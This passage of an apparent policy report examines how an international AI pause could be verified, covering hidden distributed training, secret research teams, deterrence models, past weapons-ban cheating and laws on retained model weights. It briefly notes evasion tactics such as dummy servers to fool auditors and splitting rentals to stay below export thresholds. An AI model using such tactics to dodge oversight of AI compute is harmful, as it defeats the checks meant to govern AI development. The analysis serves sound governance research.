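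*Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026) examines whether a well-funded developer could go much further. It simulates training a model like Meta's Llama 3.1-405B over 100-megabit connections between sites with no more than 16 H100-equivalents each. It assumes that governments monitor internet traffic, power and water use, satellite images and heat, and inspect any site they suspect.

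The research led to a change in the draft agreement. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) explains that the original definition of a cluster limited only computing capacity, which left a loophole for distributed training. MIRI says the limit on combined memory closes this loophole. Secretly training a frontier-scale model this way would cost nearly twice as much and require five times as many sites, bringing the total to tens of thousands, each needing visits from technicians. These figures are extrapolated from small published experiments to a scale that nobody has tried.

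The more sites a hidden network has, the more likely it is that someone will report one. Suppose that each of 20,000 sites has a 1 in 10,000 chance of someone reporting it in a given year. If the reports are independent, the chance of at least one is 86 per cent. At the same rate, the chance for a single room with a retained copy would be 0.01 per cent. One report would not necessarily expose the whole network, but MIRI expects that inspecting one site might turn up links to the others.

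Barnett lists further measures in case the memory limit is not enough. Governments could require owners to declare smaller clusters, though this would make tracking more intrusive. They could ask internet providers to look for suspicious patterns of data transfer, although he thinks a competent adversary might evade this. They could also have intelligence agencies search for hidden clusters.

Sceptics object that controlling distributed training would require controlling all distributed computing, which is unrealistic. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* treats this as the strongest argument against relying on chips to govern AI, and warns that outsiders could lose the ability to detect frontier training within a decade. For now, the scale of frontier training makes it hard to hide. Astral Codex Ten cites an estimate that training one frontier model on ordinary devices would take 5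 to 10 per cent of the world's phones and computers, which no government could enlist in secret.

### Looking for the people

Secret projects also need staff, who can talk. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, lists 28 ways to check that nobody is doing research that an agreement has banned. Eight are meant for secret projects:

- protected channels for whistleblowers
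- intelligence work on known suspects
- intelligence work to identify unknown ones
- interviews with researchers and officials
- international search warrants
- public orders from leaders to comply
- lie detection
- sting operations, in which officials pose as recruiters for a secret project or as buyers of chips

Most of the other twenty concern organisations and chips that somebody has already declared, so they would do little to find a hidden team.

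Scher ranks whistleblowers first among the eight. He suggests copying the American financial regulator's scheme, which gives informants 10 to 30 per cent of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. A country could also offer asylum to an informant's family. Scher ranks lie detection near the bottom. The Central Intelligence Agency and the NSA require polygraph tests for all their staff, but scientists have not established that the tests work for screening. Scher thinks even a weak signal could help investigators decide where to look next.

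These methods work best while frontier research depends on a small group. Scher estimates that tens of thousands of people are relevant to this research, and guesses that a legal ban would cut the total effort to between 1 and 10 per cent of its former level. Small experiments would still escape notice, since he knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of about 8 H100-equivalents. Researchers would be at greater risk of being found when they tested an idea at scale.

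Running a copy of an existing model takes a different kind of staff from building a new one. A reader asked MIRI what would stop a Latin American drug cartel from buying up idle chips, hiring researchers and building superintelligence. A MIRI researcher answered that few chips would be idle, since companies could still use them to run existing models, and that few people know how to do frontier development. That answer is reasonable for a group trying to build a new model, but much weaker for a group that has stolen a finished one, because it needs few chips and only competent engineers. Interviews with the world's leading AI researchers would probably miss such a group, and might also miss a military unit that had kept its own copy.

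Scher expects AI systems to do a substantial share of AI research, perhaps all of it, by the time any agreement starts, so a secret research team may need fewer people.

### How quickly inspectors would have to find a breach

Finding a secret project is useful only if the other side still has time to respond. In *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, models how long that time would be for a leading country and a follower six months behind it. The follower advances through its own research and by copying what the leader knows. Copying slows as the gap closes, so if the leader stops completely, the follower needs 12 months to catch up rather than six.

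If both countries pause, the gap between them stays the same but their chips keep accumulating, so a follower that starts cheating later can do its research faster and take less time to catch up.

To deter cheating, monitoring has to make it worth less on average than restraint. In Gan's example, each government values mutual restraint at 2.5, cheating without a timely response at 3.2, and an open race, which follows if the cheating is caught in time, at 1.0. If the chance of being caught in time is *q*, cheating is worth 1.0*q* + 3.2(1 − *q*) on average. This falls to 2.5 when *q* is about 32 per cent, so inspectors can deter cheating without being nearly certain of catching it. But they have to reach 32 per cent before the follower catches up, and that deadline moves closer as the pause goes on.

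| Months into the pause when cheating begins | Months for the follower to catch up | Average months to a discovery that would just deter cheating |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 31 |
| 12 | 8.6 | 22 |
| 18 | 7.1 | 19 |
| 24 | 5.7 | 15 |

Quicker discovery costs more. At the costs in Gan's example, both governments would pay for enough monitoring until month 18.9 and then prefer to race. Halving the cost extends the agreement to month 31.8, while doubling it prevents any agreement. If a country needs two months to restart its own programme after a discovery, the agreement lasts only until month 10.9 instead of month 18.9.

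Gan calls these numbers illustrative, and the precise dates deserve little weight. An agreement can still fail in this way without anyone cheating, because the parties no longer think its benefits outweigh its drawbacks. One of Plan A's contributors, writing in *five counterintuitive insights from plan a*, ranks a collapse of the deal as a bigger and more underrated risk than a secret project.

Deterrence is also a weaker goal than prevention. With a 32 per cent chance of timely discovery, a government that cheated anyway would succeed 68 per cent of the time. To cut that to 10 per cent at the start of the pause, inspectors would need to make discoveries six times as fast. That rate is more than three times what either government in the example would pay for.

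Gan's model probably overstates the speed of a small hidden project, because the follower in the model uses its whole national programme and doubles its computing every six months. Under a halt that tracked new chips, a hidden stock of chips would wear out rather than grow. The AI Futures Project's best guess is that a tenfold cut in computing makes AI-driven progress about six times slower, with an 80 per cent range of 3.5 to 8.

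If the project can still copy, that slowdown makes catching up take less than six times as long. Gan's simpler formula for the time needed to catch up with a halted leader is *T* = ln(1 + *u*)/*δ*, where *δ* is the share of the gap that copying closes each month and *u* is the initial ratio of copied progress to the follower's own. For a follower that is six months behind and needs 12 months to catch up, *u* is about 3.9. If its own research slows sixfold while copying continues at the same rate, *u* rises to about 23 and the time doubles to 24 months. The real delay would be longer, because a project also needs chips to use a copied method. But the calculation suggests that hiding research methods may matter as much as finding chips.

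A follower that had kept or stolen a copy of the leader's best model would start with almost no gap to close. In Gan's model of two equal countries, a country that cheats moves ahead at once, and no amount of monitoring deters it if simply being ahead is enough to win. If winning takes a 12-month lead, cooperation can last until month 12.4, but if it takes a six-month lead, cooperation cannot begin. Those cases assume that both countries have the same computing capacity, so a follower with a copy but few chips would be less dangerous. Its rival would still need to know about the copy to judge how much monitoring was enough, and inspectors are least likely to find a copy running on 16 chips.

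## What past weapons bans show about secret retention

Nobody has yet searched a country for a hidden AI model, but inspectors have spent decades searching for hidden nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. Some governments kept these weapons for many years after promising to give them up, while others destroyed theirs and then struggled to prove it.

### A Soviet programme with tens of thousands of staff

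The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 banned germ weapons, but *A Historical Review of Military Medical Strategies for Fighting Infectious Diseases* notes that it did not allow inspections. The Soviet Union, one of the three governments that held the treaty's official text, signed the treaty and then greatly expanded its own germ weapons programme.

*Nuclear blindness* (Davis, 1999) describes how Soviet leaders set up Biopreparat in 1973 and 1974 to hide weapons work behind civilian biotechnology. Civilian research never made up much more than 15 per cent of the activity at any of its 52 sites. Davis estimates that Biopreparat employed at least 50,000 people at its height, and the defence ministry's own sites another 15,000. The Federation of American Scientists cites a lower estimate of more than 40,000 workers, including 9,000 scientists.

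The United States abandoned its germ weapons in 1969, but Davis writes that Soviet leaders did not believe it had and thought the treaty worthless. Their programme is therefore an example of the insurance motive, in which a state keeps a banned weapon because it suspects a rival of doing the same.

Western governments missed most of this. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed dozens of people, yet a senior British official that year still called the threat of biological weapons "nebulous". Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute, exposed the programme when he defected to Britain in 1989, 17 years after the treaty. The Federation of American Scientists reports that he revealed an effort ten times larger than British or American intelligence had estimated. A second senior defector, Kanatjan Alibekov, followed in 1992, the year President Boris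 Yeltsin admitted that the programme had existed.

Even the defectors could not say for certain what remained. Western experts never got into some of the defence ministry's sites, and in 1999 Davis was still asking what had happened to the seed cultures, the small samples from which factories would have grown large stocks in wartime. A freezer of seed cultures is more like a stored AI model than a factory is, because it is easy to move and can be used to restart production later.

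Leitenberg and Zilinskas wrote a 900-page history of the Soviet biological weapons programme. The Federation of American Scientists' review of the book, *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program*, quotes them as saying that Russia may still have parts of an offensive programme, but also that the situation may be better than people fear. New Paradigms Forum's *Biosecurity, Biological Weapons Nonproliferation, and Their Future* is less cautious and says there is no sign that Russia ever got rid of the programme. Experts also disagree about what the Soviet Union had built. Davis wrote that intercontinental missiles with plague warheads were ready before 1985 and mentioned the SS-18 in this connection, but Leitenberg and Zilinskas found that the Soviet Union never completed a germ warhead for that missile.

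### Syria's incomplete declaration

Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in September 2013, weeks after rockets filled with sarin killed more than a thousand people in Ghouta, near Damascus. It declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, which other countries then destroyed. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which polices the treaty, confirmed the destruction of all 27 declared production facilities. Al-Bab (2025), a website on Arab politics, points out that some people took this to mean that Syria had no chemical weapons left, although the OPCW had certified only the destruction of what Syria had declared.

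Inspectors soon found gaps in Syria's declaration. By 2021 Syria had amended it 17 times in response, according to Al-Bab (2021), and 20 issues were still open. Bashar al-Assad's government also kept using sarin, most notoriously at Khan Shaykhun in 2017. So for years the OPCW had good reason to think that Syria had kept weapons, but it could not locate them.

That changed only after rebels overthrew Assad in December 2024. The new government let inspectors into sites they had never been able to enter. The OPCW's *Progress in the Elimination of the Syrian Chemical Weapons Programme* (2026) reports that inspectors found dozens of undeclared bombs and rockets in May 2026, with separate finds of chemicals and equipment. This was more than twelve years after Syria joined the treaty and 17 months after Assad's fall.

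In June Syria's new government added a production facility, two storage sites, a nerve-agent ingredient and empty munitions to the country's chemical weapons declaration. Arab News' *Syria destroys chemical weapons for first time since 2014* reports that inspectors confirmed the destruction of 42 aerial bombs in August. An American envoy described the bombs as empty, according to Anews' *Syria announces 1st chemical materials destruction since fall of Assad regime* (2026). Samples from barrels buried elsewhere, however, had contained two chemical warfare agents.

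A cooperative government has not been enough to complete the account of Syria's chemical weapons. In May, the OPCW reported that 19 of the 26 issues it had raised since 2014 were unresolved. It had information about more than 100 suspect sites beyond the 26 that Syria had declared, and had visited just over 20. The Syrian army opened an investigation after 75 undeclared cylinders disappeared from a site near Aleppo. In November, inspectors found more equipment that had probably been used to make or deliver chemical weapons, according to *منظمة حظر الأسلحة الكيميائية تشيد بتعاون سوريا في تدمير أسلحة*, a report from the Syrian state news agency SANA.

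The number of people who knew about the hidden weapons is not public. Syria's foreign minister said in October 2026 that 18 suspects, including senior officers, were in custody over chemical attacks. He also said that Assad's government had hidden or destroyed records (Arab News, *Syria says it has handed over 100,000 documents to chemical weapons watchdog*). Syria's ambassador to the OPCW, Mohamad Katoub, does not expect ever to have a completely accurate declaration, and blamed Israeli airstrikes among other things (interview quoted in Flatoff, 2026, *New Chemical Weapons Cache Uncovered in Syria*). After Assad fell, Israel bombed chemical weapons sites to keep their contents from extremists. The strikes may also have destroyed evidence of what had been there.

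The finds did not persuade Russia, Assad's longtime ally, which told the Security Council in September that it had "reasonable doubts" about the OPCW's findings against his government, according to The National's *Syria begins destroying chemical weapon materials in break with Assad era* (2026).

### How South Africa proved that its bombs were gone

South Africa built six nuclear bombs in secret and took them apart in 1990 and 1991. It joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in July 1991, after the work was done, so it never broke the treaty by having the bombs. The weapons programme employed about 300 people at its peak. Foreign governments had suspected it since 1977, when a Soviet satellite photographed a test site in the Kalahari desert, but the public had no confirmation until President F. W. de Klerk told parliament in March 1993.

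Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) then had to establish that South Africa had built only six bombs. Each bomb contained roughly 55 kilograms of highly enriched uranium, all of it from one plant. The inspectors relied mainly on the plant's operating records, which they used to work out how much uranium it could have produced, and compared the result with the uranium that South Africa showed them. They also interviewed former staff, visited the sites they asked to see and watched workers fill in the test shafts. Later in 1993 the IAEA reported no sign that the inventory was incomplete.

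This kind of accounting works even when it is imprecise. If inspectors can account for 400 kilograms of uranium to within 5 per cent, at most 20 kilograms could be missing, which is less than half of what one South African bomb needed.

The inspectors had no such method for the bomb's design. South Africa had destroyed its technical drawings before de Klerk's speech, and the inspectors could not calculate whether every engineer had handed in every copy. A retained copy would have mattered less than missing uranium, because nobody can build a bomb from drawings alone.

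### Why Iraq could not prove the same

After the 1991 Gulf War, the Security Council ordered Iraq to surrender its chemical, biological and nuclear weapons programmes. Iraq declared some chemical weapons and denied having any biological ones. That summer it secretly destroyed much of what it had not declared and kept few records.

Iraq hid its biological weapons for four years while United Nations inspectors were working in the country. The inspectors made their breakthrough when purchase records showed that Iraq had imported nearly 40 tonnes of growth medium, the nutrient in which bacteria multiply. Iraq could not account for about 17 tonnes of it. In July 1995 it admitted that it had produced germ agents, but it admitted to putting them in weapons only after Hussein Kamel, Saddam Hussein's son-in-law and the former head of the weapons programmes, defected to Jordan in August. Davis lists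 about 380,000 litres of botulinum toxin, 84,250 litres of anthrax spores and 25 missile warheads.

Iraq insisted that it had destroyed all of this in 1991. The claim was largely true, but after four years of lying Iraq had to prove it, and it had destroyed the evidence. In early 2003 Iraqi crews dug up the remains of old bombs for inspectors to count, and Iraq proposed to measure how much anthrax it had poured into the ground. Hans Blix, the chief inspector, told the Security Council that even a good measurement would not settle the matter, because inspectors would still have to establish how much anthrax Iraq had made.

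The United States and its allies invaded a few weeks later, partly on the grounds that Iraq still had these weapons. The Iraq Survey Group, which the United States sent to look for them, concluded in 2004 that Iraq had destroyed its undeclared chemical stockpile in 1991. It also found no sign that Iraq still had biological weapons. Soldiers found some old chemical shells, but these dated from before 1991.

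However, Mahdi Obeidi, who had led Iraq's attempt to enrich uranium with centrifuges, had buried drawings and a few key parts in a barrel in his Baghdad garden. He said that Saddam's son Qusay had ordered him to keep them. The barrel stayed there for about twelve years and needed no staff, power or maintenance. Inspectors never found it, and Obeidi handed it over to the Americans in June 2003. It posed no danger while buried, but its contents could have saved Iraq years if the government had restarted the programme.

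### Bomb designs on a smuggler's computer

By the time Obeidi dug up his barrel, smugglers were already storing nuclear designs as computer files. Abdul Qadeer Khan, a metallurgist who had helped Pakistan build its bomb, led a network that sold enrichment technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea from the 1980s. The network began to collapse in October 2003, when Western officials stopped a ship carrying centrifuge parts to Libya. Libya gave up its nuclear programme that December and handed over paper drawings of an early Chinese warhead.

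Swiss investigators later seized computers from three of Khan's suppliers, the engineer Friedrich Tinner and his sons Urs and Marco. The files included designs for a smaller and more advanced warhead. The Swiss government had the files destroyed under IAEA supervision and announced this in May 2008. Less than a year later, it disclosed that another set of copies had turned up in the archives of its federal prosecutors.

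The Swiss government wanted the designs destroyed, controlled the evidence and had international experts watching, but it still overlooked a copy in a government building. Finding copies elsewhere was far harder. David Albright, a physicist who had worked with inspectors in Iraq, warned in 2008 that the network might already have sold the designs to other governments. Nobody has publicly established whether it did, or how many people had access to the files.

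### Smallpox stocks kept in the open

Governments can also agree to let specific holders keep dangerous material openly. After the World Health Organization (WHO) declared smallpox eradicated in 1980, laboratories around the world destroyed their samples of the virus or handed them over. Since 1984 only two laboratories have been authorised to hold it, one in the United States and one in Russia. WHO teams regularly inspect both. WHO member states have repeatedly postponed destroying these last stocks, mainly so that researchers can develop vaccines, drugs and tests.

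Inspectors can therefore check that both stocks are secure, but not that no others exist. In July 2014, staff clearing out a cold store at the National Institutes of Health, near Washington, found a forgotten box holding six vials of smallpox from the 1950s. The virus in two of them could still grow. The United States had unknowingly been breaking the arrangement for some 30 years.

The Soviet Union deliberately broke the restrictions on smallpox. It openly held one of the two authorised stocks while its armed forces had a separate plan to use the virus as a weapon. Davis lists smallpox and plague as the two agents meant for attacks on enemy cities.

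Destroying every vial of smallpox would no longer make the virus impossible to obtain. Its genetic sequence is public, and in 2017 Canadian researchers announced that they had built horsepox, a related virus, from DNA they had ordered by mail. Inspectors who want to prevent the return of smallpox now have to consider genetic information as well as stored samples.

### How AI weights compare with uranium, germs and designs

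Nuclear inspectors chose to track weapons-grade uranium and plutonium, the parts of a bomb that are easiest to count. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) explains that obtaining one of these materials is the hardest step in making a bomb, while design and assembly are relatively simple. Both materials are also fairly rare and give off radiation. An AI system is stored as files, which are easy to copy and give off no radiation.

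| | Can inspectors tell how much exists? | How a holder gets more | What a holder needs to use it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons-grade uranium | Yes, by weighing it and checking production records | By running an enrichment plant | A bomb design and skilled engineers |
| Germ sample | Not reliably | By growing it in a laboratory | Production equipment and a way to spread it |
| Warhead design file | No | By copying it | Uranium or plutonium, and a workshop |
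| Model weights | No | By copying them | Chips, electricity and competent engineers |

The Khan network's files are the closest match to AI weights, because investigators learned nothing about other copies when the Swiss destroyed one set. A government that ordered a developer to delete a model would have the same problem, with many more backups to find.

However, the comparison understates the danger of a stolen model. Someone who bought the Tinners' files still had to get uranium, the hardest part of building a bomb, whereas someone who steals a model's weights doesn't have to train it, which is the hardest part of making one. The Non-Proliferation Treaty can still work after a bomb design leaks because inspectors control the material, but chip controls offer less protection against a finished model that needs few chips to run.

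Baker argues that, with enough preparation, the main problems in verifying an AI treaty would be no harder than those nuclear inspectors have managed. This would require inspection methods that protect commercial secrets and a limited system that governments could expand quickly. But his argument concerns training on thousands of specialised chips, which is closer to running an enrichment plant than to keeping a design drawing, so it does not extend to a retained copy on one small cluster.

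Model weights are safer for the holder to keep than a germ sample. Smallpox can infect the people guarding it, and the anthrax leak at Sverdlovsk gave the outside world an early clue to the Soviet programme. A model on an unplugged drive cannot leak in that way, though running it could still expose its holder.

### What exposed the cheats

Most countries appear to have kept their promises. Baker notes that almost every state without nuclear weapons joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty and did not go on to build them. This offers only limited reassurance about an AI agreement, because most of those states had neither the means nor a strong reason to build a bomb. An AI agreement would depend mainly on a few military powers, and the Soviet Union's record on germ weapons is a more relevant precedent for them than the record of a typical treaty member.

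Inspectors have often been good at noticing that a declaration was wrong, and they found inconsistencies in Iraq's purchases and in Syria's account of its programme. They were much worse at finding what was missing. Before the 1990s, nuclear inspectors concentrated on declared sites and repeatedly missed undeclared ones, and Iraq came close to building a bomb despite their visits. Governments then gave inspectors broader powers to investigate suspect sites. Baker finds that the strongest nuclear inspection systems have had no known major failures since, although they have faced few known attempts at serious cheating. Those systems look for enrichment plants, missiles and test explosions, which are all much larger than a hard drive that could hold a copy of an AI system.

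Exposure of the best-hidden items usually depended on an insider or the fall of a government. Pasechnik and Kamel defected, Obeidi came forward after an invasion, and Syria's bombs emerged after a revolution. Treaty drafters cannot schedule such events, which came between four and 17 years after the country concerned had promised to disarm. A model retained after a halt on AI development might still be valuable after that long.

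A small team would be safer from defectors than Biopreparat was. If the Soviet programme's staff averaged half of Davis's total of 65,000 between 1973 and 1989, they had worked about 520,000 person-years before Pasechnik left. At one major defection per 520,000 person-years, the chance that a member of a 20-person team would expose its copy within ten years is about 0.04 per cent. The risk is surely higher in a country with open borders and a free press, because Soviet scientists could seldom travel and faced severe penalties. Even if team members there were 100 times as likely to talk, the chance would be only about 4 per cent.

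These estimates are also based on secrets that came out. A government that kept a banned weapon and was never caught would be missing from the record, so the known cases cannot show how often cheating succeeds.

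## Which laws and enforcement measures apply to copied models

No treaty in force prohibits a government from keeping a copy of an AI model, and the main AI laws exempt armed forces. A government that keeps a copy today would therefore usually break no explicit obligation, unlike the Soviet Union, Iraq and Syria, which all broke obligations to give up weapons. American export controls come closest to restricting copies, but the United States removed its one general control on model weights in November 2026.

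### Military exclusions in European law

Article 2(3) of the European Union's AI Act, as quoted by Verfassungsblog, excludes AI systems sold or used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes". The exclusion covers any type of organisation, so a contractor that runs a model solely for an army is exempt too.

A model can move in and out of the EU AI Act's scope as its use changes, according to the Act's explanatory text (*Recital 24*, artificialintelligenceact.eu). The Act does not apply if an armed force uses a civilian system for defence, with or without modification. It does apply if someone uses a military system for policing or humanitarian work, even temporarily. A developer that sells one system for both purposes has to comply with the Act, but the Act does not restrict its customers' military use of the system.

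If the European Commission decided that a general-purpose model was too dangerous, it could ask the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall the model under Article 93 of the EU AI Act, and fine a developer that refused. Civilian customers would lose the model, but a defence ministry that already had the files could keep using them if it did so only for defence. Its own government would have to order the removal of that copy separately.

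It is less clear whether the Act applies to police and domestic intelligence agencies. Verfassungsblog points out that national security, which the Act excludes, is hard to separate from public security, which it covers. A ministry that lent its copy to detectives could therefore bring their work under the Act. But the Act regulates the sale and use of AI and does not prohibit storing the files.

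The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, has its own AI convention with even broader exclusions. Under Article 3(2), a state "shall not be required to apply this Convention" to activities that protect its national security interests, though those activities must still respect international law, including human rights (Council of Europe, 2024). Article 3(4) excludes defence without that condition: "Matters relating to national defence do not fall within the scope of this Convention." The European Commission (2025) attributes this to the Council of Europe's founding statute, which keeps defence out of its work. *Understanding the Scope of the Council of Europe Framework Convention on AI* (Opinio Juris, 2024) notes that the security exemption, like the EU's, applies to any type of organisation.

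The convention also leaves out research on systems that are not yet available for use, unless testing them could interfere with human rights or democracy. This exemption could cover an unreleased checkpoint on a laboratory's server, even one with no military connection. The preamble mentions the "decommissioning" of AI systems, and a later article asks governments to consider banning certain uses, but the convention does not require anyone to delete a model.

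### American state laws

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, applies to companies that train models with more than 10²⁶ operations. The largest must publish how they protect unreleased weights from theft, and must report serious safety incidents to the state. The law therefore addresses copying only as a matter of the developer's security. Its definition of catastrophic risk excludes lawful activity by the federal government. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, also targets large developers.

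Neither law requires anyone to delete a model. Even if one did, it would not bind the Pentagon, because under the US Constitution a state cannot directly regulate the federal government's operations. California could fine Anthropic for breaking the state's rules, but only the president, Congress or a federal court could make the armed forces give up a copy.

### The American control on weights and its removal

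In January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued a rule that controlled exports of chips and model weights. Mondaq's *BIS Issues Long-Awaited Export Controls On AI* (2025) explains that a company would need a licence to send the weights of the most advanced closed models to any country, and that BIS would normally refuse licences for countries outside a short list of allies. The rule also covered models that foreign companies trained on chips subject to American export law.

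The rule applied only to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and BIS did not believe that any existing model met that threshold. GPT-5, released in August 2025, would probably have fallen below it too, since Epoch AI's speculative estimate of its training compute works out to about 6 × 10²⁵ operations. The rule exempted open-weight models and any closed model trained with less compute than the largest open-weight one, so each release of a larger open-weight model could free more closed models from control.

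The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it was rescinding the rule, but for eighteen months it only declined to enforce it. Congress's auditor, the GAO, found that the announcement had left the original rule legally in effect (*U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security*, 2026). Commerce repealed it through a new rule that took effect on 19 November 2026, according to Dechert's *New AI Export Controls* (2026). The new rule deleted the control on weights, among other provisions, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026).

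The government can still restrict a particular model by writing to its developer. On 12 June 2026 the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, ordered Anthropic to stop exporting Fable 5 and Mythos 5 to any country and to foreign nationals anywhere. In the letter, seen by Reuters (2026), Lutnick cited the risk that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern would use the models. Mayer Brown (2026) identifies two legal grounds. One is a law that allows interim controls on emerging technologies. The other is a regulation that lets BIS require a licence by notifying a company of an unacceptable risk that its product will reach foreign military intelligence.

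Anthropic responded by switching off both models for all its customers, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). Commerce lifted the requirement on 30 June, ending what Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) calls an 18-day standoff. This was among the most abrupt shutdowns a government has imposed on a frontier model, but Anthropic kept the weights throughout. The order was meant to keep foreigners away from the models, so it did not target an American agency's own copy.

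Export law is of little use against a copy kept after a shutdown. Governments can use it to punish someone who sends weights to a foreign service, but not to recover files already sent abroad or to stop an armed force from keeping a model at home. BIS added a small control on weights in January 2026, when it began reviewing sales of H200-class chips to China case by case. National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models* reports that cloud companies receiving the chips must promise not to transfer weights trained on them. The promise covers models trained on those chips, so it would not stop anyone from running a stolen American model.

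### Chip controls, rented computing and smuggling

Controls on chips can still limit what someone does with a copy. Until November 2026, Chinese companies that could not lawfully buy the best American chips could apparently rent them in Malaysia, Singapore and other nearby countries. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) describes how data centres opened there to serve them. The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) now says these rentals were always illegal.

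The new rule requires a licence to supply advanced chips to any foreign data centre that gives companies based in China, Russia, Iran, North Korea and certain other countries more than a set amount of computing. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) puts the threshold at the equivalent of about 750 H100s. Operators already serving such customers have until mid-February 2027 to get a licence. If a data centre will not disclose who owns its customers, the chip exporter must treat that as a warning sign and resolve it before shipping.

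The threshold is low for a company training frontier models, but it allows someone with a finished model enough computing power to run many copies. At 16 chips for each instance, 750 H100s could run 46 copies of a 1-terabyte model. They could also reach the training limit in the draft halt by Scher and colleagues in about 16 days at full speed. The rule counts the combined computing power of one data centre or a group of linked ones, so on a plain reading a customer could stay below the threshold by renting from several unconnected operators. Separate restrictions on military users might still apply if the operator knew who the customer was.

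BIS may not have the legal authority to enforce all of this. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that BIS previously advised that renting out computing power was not subject to export rules. BIS also supported a bill to give it that authority, which Congress has not passed.

Smuggling weakens the controls further. Epoch AI's median estimate is that 660,000 H100-equivalents were smuggled into China through 2025, far more than prosecutors have described in court. In December 2025 the Justice Department announced that a Texas company and its owner had pleaded guilty in a scheme to export at least $160 million worth of H100s and H200s. At about $31,000 a chip, that is about 5,000 chips, less than 1 per cent of Epoch AI's estimate. In March 2026 the department charged three people linked to the server maker Super Micro over a scheme involving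 $2.5 billion in server sales. Even if all that money had bought H100s at that price, and all of them had reached China, they would make up only about 12 per cent of the estimate.

The Super Micro indictment also alleges that the accused set out thousands of dummy servers to fool auditors who came to check that the real ones were still there. As far as the published evidence shows, no court has tested this claim yet, but the same trick would work just as well on treaty inspectors who counted servers without switching them on.

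Other suspicions have not led to charges. UA.News' *US tightens controls on AI technology exports* (2026) reports that several federal agencies wanted to list the company Megaspeed as a suspected smuggler, and that Senator Maria Cantwell asked why Commerce had not acted on a classified warning in May. Malaysia plans to make data centres disclose their chip imports and power use, according to The Vanguard USA. That could help investigators match chips to buildings in a country where they now lose track of many chips.

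### Talks on military AI

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons for years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts arms such as blinding lasers. A group of experts was due to report to the treaty's review conference in November 2026. The group's draft text is about human control over weapons that select and attack targets. It would not restrict an army's right to store a general-purpose model or use one to read intelligence reports.

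Broader talks on military AI have produced only voluntary commitments. At a summit in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, 35 of the 85 countries present endorsed a declaration on responsible military use, but the United States and China did not. In November 2024, President Biden and President Xi had agreed that people, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. That agreement limits one use of a model but doesn't restrict how many copies exist or who keeps them.

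After a summit between Trump and Xi in September 2026, the American government announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which China calls the China-U.S. AI Dialogue, and a channel for discussing AI incidents. Another exchange was due by November. The announcement did not oblige either country to declare, delete or stop copying a model. If a model escaped or was stolen, one government could use the incident channel to warn the other, which might otherwise mistake a resulting attack for an attack by the first government. But a government hiding a copy could also use the channel to deny having it.

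### Enforcement from inspections to force

If governments agreed to ban a model and a rival suspected one of them of keeping a copy, the rival's mildest response would be to demand an inspection. Under present law, the suspected government could refuse. The UN Security Council could order it to cooperate, as it ordered Iraq in 1991, but the United States, China and Russia can each veto such an order, and these three include the states most likely to have a frontier military model.

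MIRI expects that leaders who feared extinction would tell a suspected government to prove it was not developing dangerous AI or have its data centres destroyed. That demand makes some sense for a large training project, since the government can open the building to inspectors. It is dangerous for a retained copy, because even an honest government cannot prove that no copy remains, just as Iraq could not prove in 2003 that it had no weapons of mass destruction.

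The November export rule raises the possibility of sanctions on countries that tolerate chip smuggling, through import restrictions and blacklisting of their companies. Such measures would penalise cheating but would not remove the copy. North Korea carried out five of its six nuclear tests after the Security Council first sanctioned it for testing in 2006. Sanctions over a copied model would also be hard to end, because governments usually lift them when the target complies, and nobody could confirm that it had.

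Cutting off chips and cloud services would have a more direct effect. A cloud company can close an account within minutes, which would stop a group that depended on rented machines. A state with its own chips could keep running its copy until the chips wore out, but denying it new ones would help contain the copy by making it harder to add instances or train a successor.

Sabotage or military force could destroy the machines if the attacker knew where they were. In March 2026, during the war that followed the American and Israeli attack on Iran, Iranian drones hit Amazon data centres in the Gulf. Amazon reported direct hits on two sites in the United Arab Emirates and damage to a third, in Bahrain, from a nearby strike. The attacks damaged the buildings and cut their power, and water used to fight the fires caused more damage. The attacks showed that a state can use fairly cheap weapons to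 put a modern commercial data centre out of action.

The attacks on Amazon's sites do not show that anyone could do the same to a hidden copy. Those sites are large, well-known buildings in cities where the company openly does business, while a hidden copy may need only one room. Amazon also advised customers to move their work to other regions. The owner of a banned model would do the same, ideally before any attack. An attacker who chose the wrong building could kill people and start a war while leaving the copy intact.

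International law would also be an obstacle to using force against a state that keeps a copy. The UN Charter allows force only in self-defence or with the Security Council's permission, and storing a file is hard to describe as an armed attack. When Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981 to prevent its use for weapons, the Council unanimously condemned the strike. Iraq then turned to enriching uranium in secret.

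### States outside an agreement

A treaty binds only the states that join it, so an agreement between the United States and China alone could leave more computing power outside its rules than a member could hide by cheating. The two countries control about 90 per cent of the computing power used to develop frontier AI, according to National Law Review. If the same share applied to the world's 20 million H100-equivalents, other countries would control 2 million, four times the upper end of MIRI's guess at how many could stay hidden after a worldwide search. The real figure could be quite different, and American companies run many of the data centres in other countries.

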